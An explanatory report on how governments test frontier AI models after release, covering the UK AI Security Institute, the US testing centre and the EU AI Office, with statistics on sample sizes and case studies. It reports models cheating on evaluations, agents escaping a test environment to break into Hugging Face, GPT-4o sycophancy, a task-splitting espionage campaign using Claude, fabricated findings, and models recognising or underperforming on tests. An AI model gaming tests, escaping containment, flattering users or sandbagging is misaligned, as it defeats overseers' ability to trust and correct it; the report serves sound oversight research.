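# Government testing of frontier AI models after public release

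## What government testing after release is and who does it

In government testing of frontier AI models, a public body runs a company's most capable AI systems on chosen tasks to find out what they can do and how easily someone could use them to cause harm. Agencies do much of this before a model is released and some of it afterwards, once people outside the developer (the company that trained the model) can use it. This later work is post-release testing, which the agencies usually call "post-deployment assessment" or "post-deployment testing". Three public bodies are central to the subject: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the European Commission's AI Office, and a small centre in the US Commerce Department that has had three names since 2023.

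### The model and the product around it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, though there is no exact threshold. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute said it picked systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones on general abilities. One rough guide was the amount of computing used in training, since more computing tends to produce a more capable model. The institute acknowledged that this approach could miss other systems that pose a risk. For example, a smaller model with specialist knowledge of biology might fall well short of the frontier in general ability.

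The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Almost everyone uses it through a product, either by opening an app or by calling a service from their own software, and the developer adds several things to the model to make that product. One is the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Many products add tools, such as web search or the ability to run code. Developers also add safeguards, which are meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are part of the model, which learns in training to refuse certain requests. Others are outside it, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and block those they flag as harmful.

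OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described such an arrangement in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), when it introduced its GPT-5.6 models that summer. The model is trained to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack. If it starts to answer anyway, classifiers check the text as it is generated. In higher-risk cases, the system may pause while a larger model reviews the whole conversation, and the user never sees the answer if that review finds it disallowed. A flag can also lead to a review of the account across many conversations, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security professional who asks similar questions for good reasons. OpenAI also keeps the most sensitive abilities out of the default product and gives some customers more access than others.

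Testers therefore need to know which version of a model they are testing. If a request for attack code produces nothing, the model may lack the skill, it may have the skill and refuse, or a classifier may have blocked its answer. These cases can look the same from the outside. GPT-5.6 came in several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the public launch, describes three models, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna, each with safeguards fitted to its abilities. Some organisations could also use versions with the same underlying model but relaxed safeguards, as the education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

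The settings used in a test also matter. GPT-5.6 can use more or less computing to reason before it answers. In a safety document for its August 2026 updates to the product, OpenAI said it ran its safety tests at the lowest setting in use, because that covers the vast majority of what people do, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper bound of the model's abilities. Both choices make sense, but the two sets of results describe the product at different settings.

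### How a model reaches the public

Most American frontier models run on servers controlled by their developers, who keep the weights there. People use the models through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer can therefore log how the model is used, change its safeguards quickly, ban accounts or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, so a government with enough computers and staff can test it without anyone's permission. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them on their own machines, and a user with modest skill can remove the model's refusals. Several of the strongest Chinese models are released this way, and the US Commerce Department's testing centre has assessed some of them. The centre is part of NIST, the US standards institute, whose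 list of the centre's work includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026.

In a staged release, the developer opens a model to selected users first and to the public later. GPT-5.6 is a good example, partly because the government was involved in the stages. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order for the federal government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, though developers could decline, Newsday reported. The procedure had not been worked out in any detail when OpenAI was ready to launch. According to *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI had been previewing the models with the government for about a month, and on 26 June it opened them to around 20 companies that the government had approved. These companies could use the models through the API and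 Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but ChatGPT users did not yet have access.

OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request and did not want the arrangement to become the norm, because it kept good tools from people who defend computer systems and from others. Hacking was one of the main worries. In OpenAI's own tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete, working attack on its own. OpenAI said the government supported a wider launch unless the extra testing raised concerns.

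The wider launch came on 9 July, thirteen days after the first. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reported that the review ran through the Commerce Department's centre and involved two cabinet secretaries and the National Cyber Director. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks.

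If an official had run a test on 1 July, it would have come before the public release but after the staff of some 20 companies had started using the models for their work. On the definition above, it would count as a test after release. This partial release affected what anyone could have learned in those two weeks. OpenAI wanted to see, among other things, whether legitimate users could get through a normal day's work without the safeguards blocking them, and a small group of trusted companies is a fair sample for that. The same group is close to useless for learning what criminals would try, because the government had picked the users to keep criminals out.

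### Kinds of access

Evaluators classify their access to a model by how much of its internals they can see. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access is full access to the model's internals, including the ability to retrain it.

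This scale leaves out two things that matter a great deal after release. One is whether the safeguards are on. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement, mentions that developers frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. Even with only black-box access to such a version, an evaluator can learn far more about what the model can do than a member of the public could. The other is the developer's usage records, which show what users asked, what the model did and which accounts the developer's systems flagged. An evaluator can't get these records from the model's weights.

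### Tests, monitoring and investigations

In a test, the evaluator runs the model and chooses the inputs. In AISI's simplest tests, the model answers a set of questions, and another AI model grades the answers against a key written by experts. Harder tests give the model tools and a long task, such as breaking into a target computer system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI also has specialists try to get harmful help from the model, and it runs studies comparing people who work with the model to people who have only a search engine. The automated tests take a few days, and the most thorough work can take several weeks. These tests do not certify that a model is safe. AISI considers the science too young for an outside test to give confident assurance of safety, and it regards test results as a snapshot.

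Monitoring means looking for patterns in real use, where the inputs come from users rather than testers. Examples include an account that repeatedly asks about the same forbidden subject, or a new way to get around the model's refusals. When people use a model through an interface, the developer does most of the monitoring because it holds the logs.

An investigation works backwards from something that has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models, including Sol, escaped a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Quartz reported that Hugging Face then analysed the traces of the attack and that the two companies set out to establish what the agents had done. Although the event began during a test, this work was an investigation because it aimed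 to reconstruct one particular chain of actions. Running the models again on new tasks could at best have helped with that.

Testing a model after release is easily confused with monitoring its use or responding to incidents, and the agencies' own wording sometimes adds to the confusion. AISI has described its post-deployment testing as a way "to monitor performance 'in the wild'", although in that work its staff choose the tasks and run the model themselves. The US centre distinguishes the activities more clearly in its output. NIST lists its assessments of particular models, a report on current practice after deployment, and guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents as separate items.

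### The three agencies

AISI has operated since November 2023, first as the AI Safety Institute and since 14 February 2025 as the AI Security Institute. Its mission is to give governments an evidence-based understanding of frontier AI safety. Its tests cover misuse (chiefly chemical, biological and cyber), effects on people and society, the ability of AI systems to act on their own in ways that limit human oversight, and the strength of safeguards. It tests models both before and after release, and the later tests also provide a baseline for comparing the next model. AISI shares its findings with developers, national security bodies and foreign partners, and publishes some of them, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The accompanying report drew on two years of tests.

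The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, announced at the AI summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, noted that the new name dropped the word "safety". *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (Nextgov, 2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but continue its testing and guidance.

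On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. By 12 October, when Reuters (2026) published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tests from before the change were published under the name CAISI.

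NIST's centre covers a narrower range of risks than AISI but has duties that AISI does not. Its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and does not include the effects of AI on people's beliefs or mental health, which AISI studies. The centre must also assess the systems of rival countries, including any hidden backdoors in them, which largely explains why it has tested so many Chinese open-weight models. Another of its duties is to protect American companies from foreign regulation that the US considers unnecessary. It gets access to American models through voluntary agreements with developers, which cover tests both before and after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST did not say how many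 took place before release and how many after.

The US center for AI safety is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News (2026). The report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, covers critics' worries about the center's independence from the White House.

The AI Office, which the European Commission set up in January 2024, enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act, adopted later that year, that deal with general-purpose AI models. AISI and CAISI work mainly by agreement with the companies, whereas the AI Office has legal authority to ask for information or access. The Act also uses a more mechanical rule to decide which models need the closest attention. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model and report serious incidents,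 among other duties.

All three can examine a model before its launch, when a bad result can still delay it. OpenAI gave a reason to test again later in its account of the GPT-5.6 preview: "No evaluation can represent every product configuration, multi-step attack, or real-world workflow." But testing again takes money and staff time, and often needs the developer's cooperation. So what can a government learn about a model after release that it could not have learned before, and what kind of access does it need to learn it?

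## Why a test result from before release goes out of date

Outside evaluators often have only days with a new model before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and the private safety lab Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days would be appropriate for most model evaluations.

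Access was no better in 2026. AISI had three working days with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. In September, AISI reportedly got no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release, though it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra days earlier (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in 2025. The length of access seems to depend more on the developer and the model than on any rule.

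Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat failed runs. These evaluators mostly run existing tests, so they will probably miss any dangerous skill that those tests don't bring out.

Evaluators also need time to work out what a score means. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted runs with cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Evaluators have to read the records of these runs, repair the tasks and run the tests again, which is hard to do in three days.

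After release, evaluators can work for months, although usually with the safeguards on. Charnock and colleagues point out that lengthening the period before release has a drawback, because over 20 business days a developer may change the model so much that the evaluators' version no longer matches the one it releases.

### The model changes

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and evaluators often get one that is not final. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in an AISI study of whether models would sabotage safety research. A product can also change after launch, because the developer can move it to a new checkpoint and keep the old name. OpenAI said in its GPT-5.6 safety report that it is "continually iterating" on its models. For older models, it used scores from recent snapshots and warned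 that these might differ slightly from its previously published scores.

AISI measured a much larger change in Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and opened it to roughly 50 partner organisations. AISI tested the model on two simulated networks. "The Last Ones" involves a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting it to taking full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

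The first results appeared in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. It did not complete Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

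AISI then received a newer checkpoint and published its results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI used budgets of up to 100 million tokens for both checkpoints (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so the newer one's results did not come from a larger budget. Neither network had active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model, so the results don't show that it could break into a well-defended company.

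The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Anthropic had also rolled out the newer checkpoint to its partners. Anyone who relied on the April results was therefore judging an older version than the one some users had. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

A model's name is a poor guide to how much the model has changed. The May checkpoint was still called Mythos Preview. The model in AISI's July 2026 cyber test was called Mythos 5, though Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes it as "the latest update for Mythos Preview".

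### What ten runs can establish

Ten runs is a small sample, so a rise from 3 successes in 10 to 6 in 10 may not mean that the success rate doubled. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two small groups. It gives the probability that, if the two checkpoints were equally good, the gap would be at least as large as the one observed.

Nine of the 20 runs succeeded. If the checkpoint made no difference, those successes would fall among the runs at random, and there are 167,960 ways to choose which nine runs succeed. In 31,060 of these, the April checkpoint has three or fewer successes. In another 31,060, it has six or more, an equally large gap in the other direction. Two equally good checkpoints would therefore produce a gap at least this large in 62,120 of 167,960 cases, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.37, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

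These ten-run results alone cannot establish an improvement. They also don't show that the checkpoints are equal, because so few runs would often miss a real improvement of this size.

Cooling Tower adds some evidence. AISI did not publish the number of April attempts on it, but if there were ten, the comparison is 0 of 10 against 3 of 10, with a p-value of about 0.21. An exact test that combines the two simulations, comparing attempts only within each one, gives a p-value of about 0.07. This result is suggestive, and it shows that testing several tasks is useful because weak results in the same direction provide stronger evidence together.

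For some purposes, the comparison matters less than the success itself. One clean success proves that a model can do something, at least in those conditions, but a run of failures is much weaker evidence that it can't. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail every attempt in about one in 20 tests of ten attempts each. The April finding that Mythos Preview "could not" complete Cooling Tower therefore didn't rule out that it could do so occasionally.

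More runs would help most. If the success rates stayed the same over 30 runs each, with 9 successes against 18, the p-value would fall to about 0.04. An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60% should plan for 40 to 50 runs of each checkpoint. This can be affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs on smaller hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Runs on the full simulations with an expensive model would cost more, and each added task would raise the total. AISI has since released a tool, optstop, that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise enough.

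The number of steps completed would also help, because a count of completed attacks doesn't distinguish a run that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 5. But the steps aren't independent. A model that can't pass step 12 never gets to try step 13, so ten runs of 32 steps are ten observations, not 320.

### Evaluators get more out of the same model

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, using better prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. It can raise a score substantially without a change to the underlying model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that someone might discover a new technique after a model's wide release, revealing that it had been released without sufficient safeguards. The paper cited Glazunov and Brand, who in 2024 improved performance on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times with techniques including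 tools and step-by-step reasoning.

Recent measurements have focused on computing time. Until late 2025, giving models more of it rarely made much difference, because they lost track of long tasks and stopped making progress. In March 2026, AISI and the security firm Irregular reported that this had changed. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain took more tokens.

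The effect is larger for the best current models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the longest hacking tasks, in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

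Results in other subjects were mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with much larger budgets than published tests normally allow. The table shows the average gain in percentage points, or in the benchmark's own points for HealthBench.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
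|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets were already large. But on HealthBench, even a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

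The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and a run counted as a success if any answer was right. In half the runs, the model learned after each submission whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Such feedback is generous for an exam but fairly realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether the break-in worked. AISI likewise expects extra computing to help most where a model can check its own work.

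An evaluator with enough money and time could have found some of these gains before release, but others become possible only later. As AISI notes, the cost per token falls, so a small group may later be able to afford an attack that only a rich organisation could afford at launch. People also build new tools around a model, and anyone who has downloaded its weights can retrain it. As a small example, R&D World reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one benchmark as a single model and 91.9 in an "ultra mode" that divides the work among several agents.

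Developers try to allow for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy of testing its models with the tools "in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. The reviewers scored that company 25% for how it described the effect of later enhancements. Testing with current tools is sensible but can't cover tools that don't exist yet. It is also unclear how much effort is enough, because some further technique will always raise the score a little.

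### The product changes

A developer can change a product's behaviour without changing the model. For instance, when GPT-5.6 operates a computer for someone, it follows a policy on which risky actions need the user's confirmation. OpenAI puts this policy in the system message and counts the ability to update it rapidly as an advantage. This lets fixes go out quickly, but a tester who checked in June whether the model asks before making a payment can't assume it will behave the same way in August.

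A test result can also go out of date when a product gains new connections. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. OpenAI gave Sol a perfect score of 1.000 for resisting known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Against attacks through web search and function calls (requests the model sends to other software), the score was 0.910. The second set of attacks was also stronger, so the type of connection does not explain the whole gap. Still, the first score would have been a bad guide to the safety of a product that later gained web search. Similarly, if a product begins to recall earlier conversations, a tester who opens a new account for every run won't see the effect.

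A developer can tighten or loosen a model's safeguards after release. OpenAI said its cyber safeguards for Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that they would get in the way of some legitimate users. It started conservatively and planned to interfere less with those users after launch while keeping the protection strong, so a request that the filters blocked at launch may later get through. OpenAI also fixes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, as people report them, so a jailbreak that worked before release may fail a month later.

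### Why developers' own retests are not enough

Developers could retest each update themselves. They know when one is coming, they have the weights, the computing power and records of past use, and they need nobody's permission. Before launching Sol, OpenAI had it write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations, taken from users who allow their data to be used to improve OpenAI's models, to forecast how often Sol would break the rules in ordinary use. When OpenAI checked this method on the older GPT-5.5, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2. No government agency could do this without the company's records, and for routine updates it would be odd to want an agency to do most of the testing.

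Some retesting already happens. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI tries to reproduce it, fixes it and tests again. OpenAI also runs automated attacks on the safeguards continuously while the model is in use, and monitors the rate of disallowed answers. One of Anthropic's safety commitments applies to "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", according to a correction in its report on Opus 4.6. If a company releases a new checkpoint under an old name, or attaches a new tool to an unchanged model, much depends on whether it decides that the result counts as a more capable frontier model.

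An outside test adds a judgement by someone who does not profit from the release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they assess. It also acknowledges that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, which leaves the public to trust either the company or somebody who has seen the evidence. Charnock and colleagues write that independent replication makes it harder for a developer to pick out its best runs.

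Outside testers can also keep their methods constant. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened, because it had since changed its method so much. Its policies, graders and data also change over time, so it advises against comparing most scores across its reports. AISI, by contrast, keeps a low limit of 2.5 million tokens on one set of tasks so that it can compare models over time, though it knows this understates what they can do. It also gives different companies' models the same tasks. GPT-5.5 completed one of them, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's newer Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10, a comparison that Anthropic could not have made by testing only its own model.

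Not every update needs a full outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, with deeper access for large jumps in ability. But someone has to decide which updates are minor, and usually only the developer knows what changed.

Some private evaluators are starting to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, though *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise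 of employee-level access. An evaluator inside the company is more likely to notice when a model changes, whereas an outside agency may not learn that a restricted model has a new checkpoint unless the developer tells it. AISI could run its second test of Mythos Preview only because it had received the newer version.

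## Risks that appear only when a model is in use

Some of a model's risks stay hidden until people use it, even if the developer never changes the model or the product around it. An evaluator might run a few thousand prompts over a few weeks, while the released model may have many millions of conversations over months, some with people who want to do harm.

### Rare failures

Suppose a tester runs a model n times and sees no failure. How high could the true failure rate still be? If the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that all n of them come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

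(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a model completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million conversations would produce 30,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, and the test results are consistent with all of these possibilities.

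A failure that occurs on average once in a million conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 test conversations. In 100 million conversations with users, it would occur about 100 times. A tester would need about three million test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The same limit applies to large companies. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested OpenAI's models on about 100,000 conversations per model. They noted that a failure must occur in roughly 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, which matches the rule of three. The rule's bound of 3/n assumes that the tester notices every failure. If an automated grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

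Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that the trials are independent. If a tester runs 100 prompts 100 times each, that makes 10,000 trials but covers only 100 situations. The second is that the test prompts resemble real ones. Suppose 1% of real conversations go past fifty messages, and the model fails in 5% of those and never in shorter ones. The overall failure rate is then 0.05%, or 50,000 failures in 100 million conversations. A tester who runs only short conversations will see none of these failures, regardless of the number of trials.

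Developers often choose safety test prompts because they are difficult or likely to make a model misbehave, not because they resemble ordinary use. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate on such prompts is weak evidence of how often users will encounter a failure.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers look for failures and can change their approach until something works. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its coding tool, which can run commands and other software for its user. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful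 break-ins.

The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also built software that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the whole attack, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an attack on it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

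Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It drew this figure from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which at their peak came several times a second. Outsiders can't check the estimate without the same records.

A simple refusal test, in which an evaluator asks for something harmful and sees whether the model refuses, would probably have missed this attack, because the attackers had designed it so that they rarely needed to ask for anything openly harmful. The pattern was much clearer across many requests, and Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and warning the victims.

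During the campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. This helped the defenders because the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic thinks other frontier models are probably open to similar misuse, but this is an inference, since it could see only how its own model was used.

### Effects that build up over time

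On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One rewarded the model in training for replies like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

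Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it. The company decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

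OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after the rollout. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test involved real users, so real use alone was not enough to reveal the problem. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the replies, and people often like a reply that agrees with them. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. One flattering answer may do little harm, but someone who asks for advice about a failing marriage every evening could receive hundreds.

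The case provides only limited evidence about slow effects. OpenAI caught the problem within days because the flattery was visible in single replies, and it did not report measuring any lasting change in users. A subtler model that gradually made people more dependent on it would be harder to catch. OpenAI also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A tester who had planned around the uses of early 2024 might not have thought to test this use.

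### Product features at scale

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Users could ask the account to alter a photo, and it would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress real women and children in photos. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images, with some checking by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

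The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, including 101 images of children. Scaled up, this gives an estimate of more than three million sexualised images, including over 23,000 of children. Because the second estimate rests on only 101 images, sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports a higher share, 2%, for images of people who looked 18 or younger, which is a broader category than sexualised images of children. An AI model judged the ages.

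A tester could have discovered in minutes that Grok would undress a person in a photo. It would have been much harder to predict that millions of such images would appear in public within days, because that depended on the feature being built into a large social network and on a craze that the company's owner helped start.

X limited image creation on its network to some paying users on 8 January. A week later it said the Grok account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. These limits did not apply to Grok's own app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The reporters needed only the public product to test this.

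The official response came mainly from regulators of online platforms. Britain's regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation on 12 January and kept it open after X announced its changes. According to the OECD's incident entry *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026), some countries, including Malaysia, temporarily banned Grok, and later safety measures led some to lift their bans.

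Ofcom has since used its legal powers to collect a large amount of information from X. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content but had not yet decided whether X broke the law (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The EU opened its own case on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). One question is whether X assessed the risks and sent the Commission a report before adding Grok's functions to its platform. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The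 case was still open in early December, when a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when regulators have yet to enforce the existing ones. She argues that the company deliberately removed Grok's safeguards or chose not to build them. If she is right, more testing before release would have helped only if someone could have made the company act on the results.

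### Many agents at once

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser. Most tests examine one agent at a time, but agents in use increasingly work alongside others. The spying campaign that used Claude is an early example of what can go wrong. Copies of Claude were together carrying out a break-in, but a check on any one of them might have found only a routine technical job.

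Agents that belong to different people can also interact, for example when one negotiates with another or both edit the same files. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and a thousand can form 499,500, not counting larger groups, so a laboratory can test only a small part of the possible combinations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on their tools and on other systems around them.

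Even a single agent's behaviour is hard to predict from ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll tested OpenAI's models on public conversations to predict how often the models would misbehave in real use. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about using a tool, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds.

### Models that recognise a test

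Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users. It may also behave worse, because it treats actions in a simulation as having no real consequences, or it may deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities.

Researchers can measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions this unprompted. In 2025, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of its training. These counts are a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

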